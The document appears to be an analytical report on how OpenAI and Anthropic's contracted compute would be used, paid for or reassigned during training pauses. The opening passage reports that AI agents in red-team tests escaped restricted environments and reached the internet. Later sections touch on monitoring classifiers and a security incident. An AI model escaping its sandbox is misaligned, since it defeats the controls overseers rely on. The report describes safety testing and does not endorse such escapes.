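During the September pause, OpenAI tested its defenses by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, Reuters reports. The agents found ways to escape and to reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it restarted training. Running the agents takes inference, so the tests probably occupied some research machines while training was stopped. OpenAI has also decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident, according to IANS. That permanently freed the machines from that run, and the obvious use for them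 was OpenAI's other frontier runs, which restarted within days.

The 2026 pauses are therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a long one. OpenAI expected to restart soon, had plenty of other research to run, and needed working clusters to test its new safeguards, so it had very little reason to give up any machines. A year-long halt to all research would differ in each of these respects.

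### Safety work and monitoring

Safety research is the use for freed machines that best fits the purpose of a pause, and some of it needs little capacity. Experts told Forlini that the compute for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI spends about $5.7 million an hour on compute, so the investigation took about one to three hours' worth of its normal compute spending.

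Training models to behave better takes far more compute, because researchers have to repeat parts of the training process and test the results. OpenAI says it now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of its RL runs. But a strict halt would stop much of this work, because it involves training frontier models. A halt like the one in September, which covered evaluation, would also interrupt a lot of safety testing unless the lab made exceptions for it.

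Monitoring also takes a lot of compute. After the July incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier flagship. In August, it extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Classifiers check the model's internal activity as it runs and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which need more compute. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers.

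The Next Web points out that OpenAI did not say how much of its compute this monitoring covers. If all the machines in the R&D half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 had been running monitored inference, the monitoring would have needed about 0.17 million H100e. The true figure must be lower, because pretraining and many experiments don't involve a model using tools.

Pausing training also reduces the need for monitoring, since OpenAI doesn't have to monitor an RL run it has stopped. Monitoring is therefore not a use for the machines that a pause frees. When training restarts, the need for monitoring returns, and the same runs take more compute than before. A lab that plans to resume therefore has a reason to keep its spare machines.

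Monitoring customers' use is an exception because it continues during a pause. OpenAI also planned to monitor Astra-class models in its products. If the overhead were again 20% and the monitoring covered all of OpenAI's inference, it would take another 0.17 million H100e, about two thirds of what halting one Astra-sized run would free. At first it would cover only a fraction of that inference, so the real figure would be smaller.

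### Serving more customers

Inside either company, only serving customers could use hundreds of thousands of extra H100e for a long time. Anthropic says it already has more demand than its compute can serve. OpenAI has more than a billion users, many of whom pay nothing, and it has started to earn money from them through advertising. It could use the extra compute to raise usage limits or offer its more expensive models to more people.

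OpenAI has already moved chips from Sora, its video generator, to its coding products because that use seemed more valuable. Both uses were inference, however, so the move is weaker evidence of how easily a company could switch a training cluster to other work.

Halting one training run of Astra's size would add almost 30% to the compute OpenAI had for inference at the end of 2025. If demand grew as fast as the company's compute spending, which roughly triples each year, customers would need the extra compute within three months. Halting all research would double its inference compute, and demand would take seven or eight months to catch up.

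These estimates leave out the new machines that suppliers would keep delivering. OpenAI and Anthropic ordered those machines for both research and customers, so in a long research halt each company would soon have far more than its customers needed, unless demand grew even faster than its fleet. The natural response would be to take less new capacity where the contracts allow it or, in Anthropic's case, to let its expensive short-term deals end.

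Demand might also weaken. A lab that has stopped training keeps selling the same models while its competitors release better ones, and some of its customers will switch. This would hardly matter in a pause of a few weeks but could matter a great deal in a pause of a year, and more so if only one lab paused. If both labs stopped together, customers would have fewer alternatives, and serving them would probably absorb more of the spare capacity.

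### Whether training clusters can serve customers

Machines moved from research to serving customers would probably not be ideal for the work. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips constantly exchange results, which requires an expensive high-speed network. Answering a user takes a much smaller group of chips, so most of a training cluster's network capacity would go unused. Some chips, including OpenAI's own Jalapeño, are designed for inference and may well do it more cheaply.

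These objections are mostly about cost. The lab has already committed to pay for the cluster, so the extra network is no reason to leave the chips idle. In practice, the hardware at Abilene and Anthropic's Trainium2 chips are used for both training and inference. The restrictions that OpenAI imposed in July applied to frontier models running in its research clusters, so those clusters were already doing inference, though for researchers rather than the public.

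Distance from users can delay each reply by a fraction of a second, which hurts a voice conversation but barely affects a coding agent that works for ten minutes. A remote campus in Texas is therefore better suited to long tasks, and a lab could move those there while keeping its quickest services closer to users.

Security could be a bigger obstacle than hardware, at least for OpenAI, which has spent months cutting its research environments off from the internet. To serve customers online from a research cluster, OpenAI would have to reopen connections it had closed, or separate some of the machines from the rest and set them up again. Before resuming training on them, it would have to restore the stricter controls and test them. That would hardly be worth the trouble for an 11-day pause, and chips not needed for the permitted research and testing could easily have sat idle. If a pause lasted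 several months, the revenue from customers would very likely justify the work.

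## What the contracts require when a lab stops using its machines

A lab that stops training can usually keep its machines for as long as it pays for them, even if it leaves them switched off. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, which is public in redacted form, allows this, and Anthropic's descriptions of its largest deals suggest similar terms. The main exception is Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which either company can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

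### OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave

The most detailed evidence comes from CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025. It most likely covers the deal, worth up to $4 billion through 2029, that *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal* (Ludlow, 2025) reported a week later. CoreWeave blacked out some passages before filing the agreement. The quantities, prices and dates are in separate order forms, which override the main agreement where they conflict, so the hidden terms could change some of what follows.

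Under its agreement with CoreWeave, OpenAI reserves specified machines for its exclusive use. CoreWeave may measure how much of the capacity OpenAI is using, but nothing in the public text lets it take machines back for being idle. OpenAI may use the machines for any part of its own business, including services for its customers, so it could move a cluster from training to serving ChatGPT without asking CoreWeave. It can't rent the cluster to another company unless CoreWeave agrees.

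OpenAI also can't cancel just because it no longer needs the machines. The public text of its contract with CoreWeave allows termination only for cause, meaning that one side commits a serious breach and fails to fix it in time, or becomes insolvent. Leaving chips idle is not a breach. CoreWeave gave up the right to terminate over unlawful use of its machines and can only claim compensation, so an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face probably wouldn't let it reclaim a cluster.

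OpenAI very likely has to pay for machines it doesn't use, though this depends on the order forms. *Wiki/Primary documents* describes OpenAI's earlier CoreWeave contract, worth up to $11.9 billion, as take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays whether or not it uses the machines. Under the May agreement, OpenAI also can't avoid fees by refusing the service during the transition period after a termination.

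If OpenAI stopped paying, CoreWeave could end the agreement after a grace period of undisclosed length. It would normally keep the machines running for OpenAI for a while longer. CoreWeave would then have to make its best efforts to sell them or set them up for a new customer, and deduct the proceeds from OpenAI's debt.

Nothing in the public text stops CoreWeave from choosing one of OpenAI's competitors as the new customer. A lab that wanted to keep its machines away from rivals would therefore have to keep paying. OpenAI must warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay within the next four months, which would give CoreWeave time to look for a replacement.

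A competitor could also take over the contract. OpenAI may transfer it with CoreWeave's consent, which CoreWeave can't unreasonably refuse. OpenAI doesn't need consent to transfer the whole agreement to a company that buys substantially all of OpenAI's assets. Both routes depend on OpenAI's cooperation. A rival that bought CoreWeave would normally inherit the duty to reserve the machines for OpenAI.

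### Whether a voluntary pause is force majeure

A force majeure clause excuses a company that can't meet its obligations because of an event outside its control, such as a war or a natural disaster. A lab might argue that a serious safety incident had forced it to stop training.

This argument would almost certainly fail under the CoreWeave agreement. The clause doesn't excuse either side's payments, and it covers only unforeseeable events beyond a company's reasonable control. A decision to pause is within a lab's control, even if the lab has very good reasons for it. CoreWeave would still be providing the machines, and OpenAI has to pay for any service CoreWeave provides.

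OpenAI would be much better off if the problem were on CoreWeave's side. If a power failure shut down the data center, OpenAI would owe nothing for the lost service and could cancel the affected order after 30 days. The clause that covers power failures also lists government actions and restrictions, so OpenAI would have a stronger argument for using it if a government ordered a pause than if OpenAI chose to pause.

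Other suppliers' clauses may be worded differently, but a supplier that had borrowed billions to build a cluster seems unlikely to agree to bear the cost if its customer chose not to use it.

### Minimum spending at the large clouds

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts over several years. Google's minimum has risen to $121.3 billion, bringing the total for the three companies to $276.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

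Mint's *Explained* reports that the Amazon contract includes a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. A pause wouldn't let Anthropic cancel, because it can do so only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract.

The effect of a pause depends partly on when Amazon compares actual spending with the minimum, and the published accounts don't give that timing. Suppose Anthropic would normally spend $11 billion a year, exactly enough to reach $110 billion over ten years, and a pause cut one year's spending in half. If Amazon checked every year, Anthropic would owe $5.5 billion for that year. If Amazon checked only at the end, Anthropic could make up the shortfall by spending about $600 million more in each of the other nine years, so a pause of a few months might cost it nothing extra.

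A promise to spend a certain amount doesn't reserve any particular machines. Amazon built the Rainier campus for Anthropic, so Anthropic probably has firm rights to the chips there. It may have no such rights to ordinary cloud capacity it hasn't ordered. Amazon might then be free to sell that capacity to someone else and still collect the minimum Anthropic promised to spend.

Reuters found that about 80% of the $518 billion of spending in Anthropic's September draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK. SpaceX's agreements, then capped at $84.5 billion, could account for most of the remaining $104 billion or so.

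A contract is easier to leave before the supplier has delivered the machines. For example, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026, but could terminate if SpaceX hadn't provided the chips by September 30, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). After a month's grace, Google could also choose to take fewer chips at a lower fee, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic or OpenAI has similar rights, a late delivery during a pause would let it leave the contract, which the pause alone would not do.

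### SpaceX and Nscale

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years, nearly $45 billion in total. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that either party could terminate the agreement "upon 90 days' notice" (quoted in Willison 2026). Leaving would have cost Anthropic three more months of fees, or $3.75 billion, about 8% of the total.

A few days later Elon Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side could end it with 90 days' notice. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* points out that SpaceX's filing hadn't mentioned the six months. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short lease. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him promising Anthropic a reasonable "off-ramp" but adding that SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if compute became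 very scarce.

Anthropic and SpaceX have since made it harder to leave quickly. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that either side could have given notice from about August 2026 under the original terms. Anthropic's October filing describes two agreements. Notice can be given from January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May 2027.

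At the new full monthly fee of about $3.1 billion, a 90-day notice period costs about $9.3 billion. If Anthropic had decided at the start of December 2026 to leave both agreements as soon as it could, it would have owed roughly $13 billion to $19 billion, depending on how the fee is divided between them. That is much more than $3.75 billion but only about 11% to 16% of the $120.5 billion ceiling.

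Anthropic's contract with Nscale has almost the same reported value as the original SpaceX deal. The Nscale contract runs for six years and averages about $7.5 billion a year. Published accounts of it don't mention any right for Anthropic to leave early.

| | SpaceX, current terms | Nscale |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum value | $120.5 billion | $44.6 billion |
| Can Anthropic leave early? | Yes, at 90 days' notice from January or March 2027 | No such right reported |
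| Can the owner take the machines back early? | Yes, on the same terms | No such right reported |
| Cost to Anthropic of leaving after the first full year | About $9.3 billion | Up to about $37 billion if there is no exit |
| Main uncertainty | Whether either side gives notice | Whether Nscale can finance and build the site |

The Nscale cost assumes five more years of payments and no credit for renting the machines to someone else. Anthropic might owe much less if its contract had a clause like CoreWeave's. It might owe nothing if Nscale failed to get its financing, because there would be no machines to pay for.

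The short notice period can also hurt Anthropic. In a pause, Anthropic could stop paying SpaceX within months, but it couldn't keep the machines if SpaceX wanted them for its own models. SpaceX could give notice even if Anthropic were paying on time and using every chip. But Musk said in November that Anthropic was "extremely likely" to keep renting, according to IBTimes UK.

### What the suppliers tell their investors

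Suppliers report a backlog, which is contracted revenue they haven't earned yet. This figure doesn't depend on whether customers are using the machines, so a lab that paused training and kept paying would leave its suppliers' backlogs intact.

SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google had a combined headline value of about $75 billion, but it reported a backlog of only $14.1 billion in contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed that quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Because the deals have a short notice period, SpaceX presumably left out most of the payments that could still be canceled. The minimum payments Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft are much firmer, and Sean describes them as a floor under those companies' backlogs.

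Oracle had a backlog of $638 billion at the end of May 2026, and OpenAI's contract is a large part of it. In its annual report, Oracle (2026) warned that if a key customer couldn't pay, it could be stuck for years with data center space that earned nothing. It added that its leases usually differ in length from its customers' contracts, and that it might be unable to re-lease or reassign the space on acceptable terms. Oracle's lease at Abilene runs for 15 years, while its contract with OpenAI there reportedly lasts five.

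Oracle would therefore care much more about whether OpenAI paid than whether it trained anything. CoreWeave also warned investors about non-payment, using OpenAI as an example. Such warnings are routine, but they suggest that a long pause would worry suppliers mainly because it could weaken OpenAI's finances.

### When lenders have a say

If a lender is relying on the lab's payments, the lab and the owner may be unable to agree on an early release without the lender's consent. A credit agreement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha shows that CoreWeave transferred its March 2025 agreement with OpenAI, or at least the first order under it, to a subsidiary that then borrowed money. Under loans like this, the borrower normally needs the lenders' approval to cancel or substantially change the contract that provides the money for repayment. If OpenAI asked to hand back the machines, the lenders would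 probably insist on a large exit payment or a new customer they considered at least as safe.

In a default, the lenders could end up deciding what happens next. They would want the new customer or buyer most likely to repay the loan, which could easily be a well-funded competitor of OpenAI.

Nvidia could reduce the pressure on CoreWeave to accept the first offer, because it has agreed to pay for up to $6.3 billion of capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell to other customers through April 2032, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. The terms that determine whether this would cover machines OpenAI gave up aren't public. The agreement wouldn't apply while OpenAI was still paying for the machines, since CoreWeave would already have sold that capacity.

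Anthropic also gets financing from some of its suppliers. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion stages, and Anthropic must reach a certain amount of computing capacity before it can draw each one. A pause that delayed new capacity could therefore leave Anthropic with less cash while it was paying for machines it wasn't using.

### What idle machines cost

If half of the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026 went to R&D, leaving every research machine idle would waste $25 billion a year, or about $1 billion every two weeks.

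OpenAI's two-week pause in August almost certainly cost much less than that, because it stopped only certain reinforcement learning runs. If OpenAI had instead idled a cluster the size of the one that trained Astra, about 15% of its fleet at the end of 2025, two weeks would have cost around $290 million. That estimate is probably too high for August, because the fleet had grown by then.

Anthropic's costs would now be about as large. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use of Claude. If that share held in the third quarter, leaving this compute idle for two weeks would have cost about $1 billion.

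The lab owes these amounts as rent whether or not it uses the machines, so idling them doesn't add to its bill. But it loses the use it could have made of them, or the rent it could have saved by giving them up. Both companies can afford a short pause, but a year is harder, especially if customers start to leave.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic's compute costs went from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later, because revenue grew faster than the costs it had committed to. If revenue fell, those committed costs would take up a larger share of it. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that suppliers could hold Anthropic to contracts lasting years, while many of its customers could leave at any time.

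Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months to September 2027. It raised about $81.3 billion when it went public in November, which could in principle cover those commitments on its own, although the company also has to pay staff and other bills.

The following years are much more expensive. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If that includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the rest averages about $117 billion a year. In a pause of several years, Anthropic would need to keep earning a lot of money from its products or renegotiate. Otherwise, it could default and lose control of the machines.

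### Who may reassign the machines

The evidence is much stronger for some contracts than for others. The terms of OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Oracle, its largest suppliers, are among the least known.

| Contract | Who decides while the lab pays | Who could reassign the machines after an exit or default | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reserved machines at CoreWeave | OpenAI, for its own business | CoreWeave, probably with its lenders | Public text, with redactions and no order forms |
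| Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Anthropic for machines reserved for it; possibly the cloud company for the rest | The cloud company | Anthropic's filing gives the minimums and some exit terms |
| Anthropic's SpaceX agreements | Anthropic, until either side's notice runs out | SpaceX | Main terms described in both companies' filings |
| Chips leased to Anthropic through Broadcom | Anthropic | The leasing company and its lenders | Anthropic's filing and press reports |
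| Anthropic's Nscale deal | Probably Anthropic | Probably Nscale and any lenders | Price and length reported; exit terms unknown |
| OpenAI's deals with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon | Probably OpenAI, at least for dedicated clusters | Probably the owner | Exit terms unknown |

Under most of these contracts, a lab that keeps paying can leave its reserved machines idle and prevent anyone else from using them. The owner would have to wait for the contract to end or persuade the lab to give up the machines. SpaceX, however, could give notice once the initial period was over and have its machines back about three months later. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might also be able to use capacity that Anthropic had promised to pay for but had not reserved.

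Blocking a rival this way is expensive. A cluster the size of the one that trained Astra, about 250,000 H100e, would cost roughly $2.8 billion to $4.4 billion a year at 2025 rental prices. OpenAI could probably afford to leave one such cluster idle for a year if it had a strong reason to. Leaving all its research machines idle would cost several times as much.

The lab would also have a growing incentive to make a deal. AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings* reports that Oracle recently renewed or resold GPU capacity for 20% more than before. An owner might therefore gladly release a lab from its payments to charge someone else more. A lab that wanted to stop paying rent but keep the machines from a competitor would have to make that a condition of the release, and the owner would probably expect to be paid for agreeing.

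## Whether cloud owners would give the capacity to their own AI teams

If OpenAI or Anthropic gave up some machines and the owner were free to choose who got them next, Oracle and CoreWeave could only rent them to someone else, because neither has a frontier lab. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and SpaceX develop AI models as well as renting out chips, so each would have to weigh using the machines for its own research against renting them out.

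No cloud owner's AI team could take over OpenAI's largest known training cluster, which is at Abilene. Oracle owns the chips there, and a rival lab could get them only by becoming Oracle's customer. Anthropic is more at risk of losing capacity to an owner's team, because Amazon, Google and SpaceX own most of the machines it uses and all three have AI teams.

### How the owners divide scarce chips

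Microsoft has explained most clearly how it divides new capacity. On a January 2026 earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood said that Microsoft's own products come first, mainly the Copilot assistants for office work and programming. Research and development comes next, and Azure's customers get "the remainder" (Microsoft, 2026). She added that Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. It grew 39%, so Microsoft gave up at least a percentage point of Azure's growth to keep some of those GPUs for itself.

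This order puts Microsoft's researchers ahead of its waiting cloud customers, but it puts Copilot ahead of both. Much of Copilot runs on OpenAI's models, so a cluster that Microsoft kept for itself could easily end up running GPT for office workers. The order applies only to chips that customers haven't already reserved.

Hood's comments in July point the other way. She said Microsoft had found some extra capacity during the quarter by running its chips more efficiently and installing new ones faster, and that the extra capacity for Azure was "quickly monetized" (Microsoft, 2026). In April, Microsoft also told investors that opening its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin six weeks early let it recognize revenue sooner.

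The two accounts are consistent if Microsoft sets aside chips for research when it plans ahead, and sells unexpected capacity to customers who are already waiting. A sudden pause would free up machines unexpectedly, so Azure customers might well get them first, and the researchers might get more the next time Microsoft divided up its fleet. It is hard to be more precise, because Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that the company gave no new figure in July for how it splits capacity between its own products and its largest Azure customers.

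Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said at an investor conference in March 2026 that half or just over half of the company's machine learning compute would go to Google Cloud that year. According to the transcript from Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026), her team adds up demand from inside and outside the company, estimates the return on each use, and checks often whether to move capacity. She gave the self-driving car company Waymo as an example of a project that pays off only after many years, so research at Google doesn't have to earn as much next quarter as a paying customer would.

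The Cloud half doesn't all go to outside customers, because Google Cloud also runs the business versions of Gemini, Google's own AI model. Epoch AI had to allow for this when it estimated Google DeepMind's share:

1. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were running.
2. DeepMind's models used an estimated 35% of the Cloud half, mainly to serve businesses.
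3. DeepMind used an estimated 57% of the other half, for research and consumer products. Search, advertising and other services used the rest.
4. The average of 35% and 57% is 46%, or about 1.58 million H100e.

The two percentages in the middle are partly guesswork, and Epoch AI's range for DeepMind's overall share runs from 32% to 67%. If Google divided a released cluster of 250,000 H100e (about the size of the one that trained Astra) the way it divides the rest of its fleet, DeepMind would get about 115,000 H100e, and some of that would go to serving users. Epoch AI also cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, that about 40% of Google's compute goes to DeepMind's training. That share would give DeepMind's researchers 100,000 H100e, enough for a lot of experiments but less than half of what OpenAI used for its flagship run. Google could also decide to give DeepMind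 the whole cluster.

How Amazon divides its compute is much harder to see. In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that it knew little about how much frontier work Amazon or Microsoft does internally, and that both could already have a lot of compute for it. SpaceX has shown its preference more directly by renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic when it could have kept the site for its own lab.

### Why the owner's team might get the machines

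The owner's AI team could start using the capacity sooner than an outsider because it needs no new contract and the company's engineers already run the machines. Google's researchers also use the same type of chip as its cloud customers. Ashkenazi said that Alphabet relies mostly on TPUs internally and called the ability to move capacity to where it is needed "incredibly important."

The cloud owners' own AI researchers also want more compute. Ashkenazi told analysts in July that Google was still short of capacity, with strong demand from cloud customers and "across the business", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Microsoft's operating expenses rose 10% in the quarter to June, partly because it spent more on computing capacity for research, and Hood expected that spending to continue.

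The largest cloud owners can afford to give up the rent from a large cluster. At 2025 prices, a cluster of Astra's size would rent for roughly $2.8 billion to $4.4 billion a year. Microsoft made a profit of $36.6 billion in the three months to September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*). At that rate, giving up a year's rent would cost Microsoft about 2 to 3% of its annual profit.

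But a company as rich as Microsoft doesn't have to wait for a customer to pause. It has been adding about a gigawatt of capacity every quarter. A cluster of 100,000 GB200s draws about 0.2 GW, which Microsoft adds in less than three weeks. Some of the new capacity is for ordinary servers, and Microsoft has already promised a lot of the rest to customers. Even so, it could probably have given its researchers a cluster of this size already if it had thought that was the best use of the chips. A pause at OpenAI would make the decision easier, but Microsoft would still have to prefer giving the machines to its researchers over renting them out.

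### Why paying customers might come first

Microsoft and Google have both promised customers a great deal of future service. Microsoft's backlog was $678 billion at the end of June. Google Cloud's was $561 billion at the end of September, according to La Gazette France's *La publicité ralentit chez Google, l'action dévisse*. It was just over $240 billion when Ashkenazi spoke in March.

Google has struggled to meet demand for cloud computing. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said after the first quarter that Cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had had enough compute, according to Converge Digest's *Google Cloud hits 20B quarter fueled by AI infrastructure boom* (2026). By October, Google had begun renting capacity from other suppliers for its AI customers, after relying on its own data centers. If Anthropic gave back some TPUs, Google could use them for these customers and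 rent less.

But these backlogs make the queue for AI chips look longer than it is. Microsoft's backlog includes Office subscriptions and ordinary cloud services. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of it in January, or roughly $280 billion. If OpenAI gave up machines and Microsoft released it from the payments, that part of the backlog would shrink. The remaining $350 billion or so came from a wide range of customers, who would still want capacity.

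Customers also bring in money right away, while research may earn nothing for a year or more. Azure's sales rose 48% to $33.2 billion in the quarter to September, and Microsoft expected growth of 49 to 50% in the next quarter. The analyst Dan Ives said of the September quarter that "the capacity landed and demand filled it" (quoted in The Daily Upside, *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room*).

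The way Microsoft buys chips gives it another reason to look for a paying customer. Hood said in January that its GPU contracts with some of its largest customers last for the full useful life of the chips. In October 2025, she said Microsoft bought such equipment to match the length of customers' contracts, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. If OpenAI left early, Microsoft would own chips that it had expected OpenAI to pay for. This would matter less to Microsoft if OpenAI paid a large fee to leave, since the fee would cover some of the cost of using the chips for research.

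Microsoft could also respond by buying fewer new chips. An analyst asked Hood in July what the company would do if the industry had built too much. She replied that it could slow its purchases of CPUs and GPUs, which it can order at relatively short notice, and that its own apps could use some of the capacity. If Microsoft canceled an order for new chips and used OpenAI's old ones instead, neither its researchers nor its customers would get more compute than it had already planned.

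### What the owners' stakes in the labs change

Microsoft, Google and Amazon would be competing with companies they partly own. The percentages below are probably lower now, because both labs have since issued new shares.

| Owner | Known stake | Other income from the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025; a smaller investment in Anthropic | A reported 20% of OpenAI's revenue through 2030; rent from both labs |
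| Google | 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 | Rent, and a share of Claude sales through its cloud |
| Amazon | $8 billion committed to Anthropic by the end of 2024; in April 2026, another $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion more later; also an investor in OpenAI | Rent from both labs, and a share of Claude sales through its cloud |
| SpaceX | None reported | Rent from Anthropic |

These investments are large enough to affect the owners' results. Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic shares in the quarter to June. Alphabet also owns shares in SpaceX, and a fall in their price was the main reason for an $8.7 billion reduction in its third-quarter profit. So Google has some financial interest in the success of two of DeepMind's competitors.

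The Daily Upside reports that Microsoft received $10 billion from its OpenAI revenue share in the quarter to September. That looks too high for one quarter, because at a 20% share OpenAI would have needed $50 billion in sales in three months, as much as it expected to spend on compute in the whole year. The $10 billion most likely includes something else, such as income that Microsoft booked early.

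A minority stake in an AI company gives a cloud owner a reason not to give the capacity to its own AI team, but not a very strong one. Suppose a customer who spends $100 with OpenAI switches to one of Microsoft's own models. Microsoft loses its $20 share of the revenue. If OpenAI would have made a $20 profit on the sale, Microsoft also loses about $5 through its 27% stake. But it receives the full $100, so it comes out ahead if it can serve the customer for less than about $75. Microsoft would also have to subtract any rent it lost from OpenAI, but in this case OpenAI has already given up the machines.

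An owner's stake in a lab could have more influence on how long the owner lends its researchers the machines. An owner with shares in a paused lab would lose money if the lab couldn't restart, so it might want to keep the machines available. A new outside customer would probably ask for a contract of several years, whereas the owner's researchers could use the machines for experiments and hand them back when the lab was ready. So if everyone expected the pause to end, the stake could make the owner more likely to lend the machines to its own team temporarily. SpaceX has no known shares in Anthropic to protect, so it would have less reason to hold machines for Anthropic's return.

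### Which chips suit which team

**Amazon** designs Trainium and would have the easiest time reusing the capacity. It might also struggle to find other customers for so many chips at once, since Epoch AI calls Anthropic by far the largest outside customer for Trainium. OpenAI could take some, unless it was pausing too. Trainium2 is also less attractive to outsiders because it provides almost a quarter less computing per megawatt than the typical mix of Nvidia chips and TPUs. Amazon could use the chips to serve models to its cloud customers, but its own AI team would be an obvious candidate for any it couldn't rent out.

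**Google** has an even better technical fit, since DeepMind already trains on TPUs, which made up about three quarters of Google's computing power at the end of 2025. But Google also has more potential TPU customers than it once did. Converge Digest reports demand from financial firms and high-performance computing users, and Google plans to deliver TPUs to some customers' own data centers. DeepMind would need a separate deal to get the TPUs that Anthropic leases through Broadcom.

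**Microsoft** would get mostly Nvidia chips back from OpenAI, which almost any AI team can use. Its superintelligence team, which develops its most advanced models, was due to use Microsoft's own Maia 200 chip first for inference and for generating training data. The Nvidia clusters would therefore help if the team wanted to do a very large training run.

**SpaceX** would have the simplest job. Its lab used Colossus 1 before Anthropic did, and the site has Nvidia chips.

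The same flexibility makes Nvidia clusters easier to rent out. If Microsoft or SpaceX got one back, outside customers would probably compete with the company's own researchers for the machines, while Amazon's researchers would face less competition for Trainium.

### Whether the machines could run a frontier model

For a large training run, it matters a lot whether the released machines are in one place. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Indiana campus had nearly twice the capacity that OpenAI used to train Astra. Half of the campus would be almost enough for a run of that size if it were all on one network. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100 equivalents and would be large enough.

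The position is less clear at Microsoft and Google. If OpenAI gave up 250,000 H100e scattered across ten Azure data centers, Microsoft's team could use them for experiments but would struggle to combine them for one training run. Distance doesn't always prevent this, since Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated network and says they work together as a single "AI superfactory". But it planned that connection for large-scale training, and there is no reason to think that all its older sites have anything similar. It also isn't public which of Microsoft's clusters OpenAI uses, so it is quite uncertain whether a pause would free one large enough.

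The time an owner needs to install new chips gives a rough upper limit on how long a handover would take. In May 2025, CoreWeave said it took about three months from delivery until the chips earned money, and by late 2025 this had fallen to weeks, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft cut the time needed to put new GPUs into service in its largest regions by nearly half in the year to June 2026.

A working cluster should be quicker, because the chips, power and cooling are already in place. The owner would have to erase the previous lab's data, change who has access, and test the network. It would then have to copy in its own training data, because training needs a lot of storage close to the chips, as Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in January. A team that already used the same type of chip could probably start small experiments within days and a large run within a few weeks.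 If the team's software was written for a different chip, the move could take months.

Researchers also need to have a large run ready. They usually spend a long time choosing a model's design and preparing the data before they commit a hundred thousand chips to it. A team that received a cluster unexpectedly would most likely begin with smaller jobs. A pause of a few weeks might end before the owner's team had trained anything large.

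### How much each team would gain

The extra capacity would matter most to a team that has little already. The figures below describe a severe case, in which OpenAI and Anthropic stopped all research at the end of 2025 and returned every machine they used for it. SpaceX wasn't yet renting to Anthropic then, so its row uses Colossus 1.

| Owner | Its own team's compute (million H100e) | Most it could get back (million H100e) | Possible effect |
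|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.58 | 0.3–0.4 | Up to a quarter more |
| Amazon | Under 0.4 in Trainium2, plus an unknown number of other chips | About 0.3 | Could double its Trainium2 capacity |
| Microsoft | Unknown | About 0.4–0.75 | Probably large |
| SpaceX | 0.62 at the end of 2025 | 0.3 | Half of its 2025 fleet |
| Oracle, CoreWeave | No frontier lab | Not applicable | None |

The Google and Amazon rows are based on Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's chip mix, which was about 540,000 H100e of Trainium2 and about 650,000 H100e of Nvidia chips and TPUs. If research took 50 to 60% of each part, Amazon would get back 270,000 to 320,000 H100e of Trainium2. Google would get back less than the 320,000 to 390,000 H100e that research took from the other part, because Anthropic was renting some of those Nvidia chips from Amazon.

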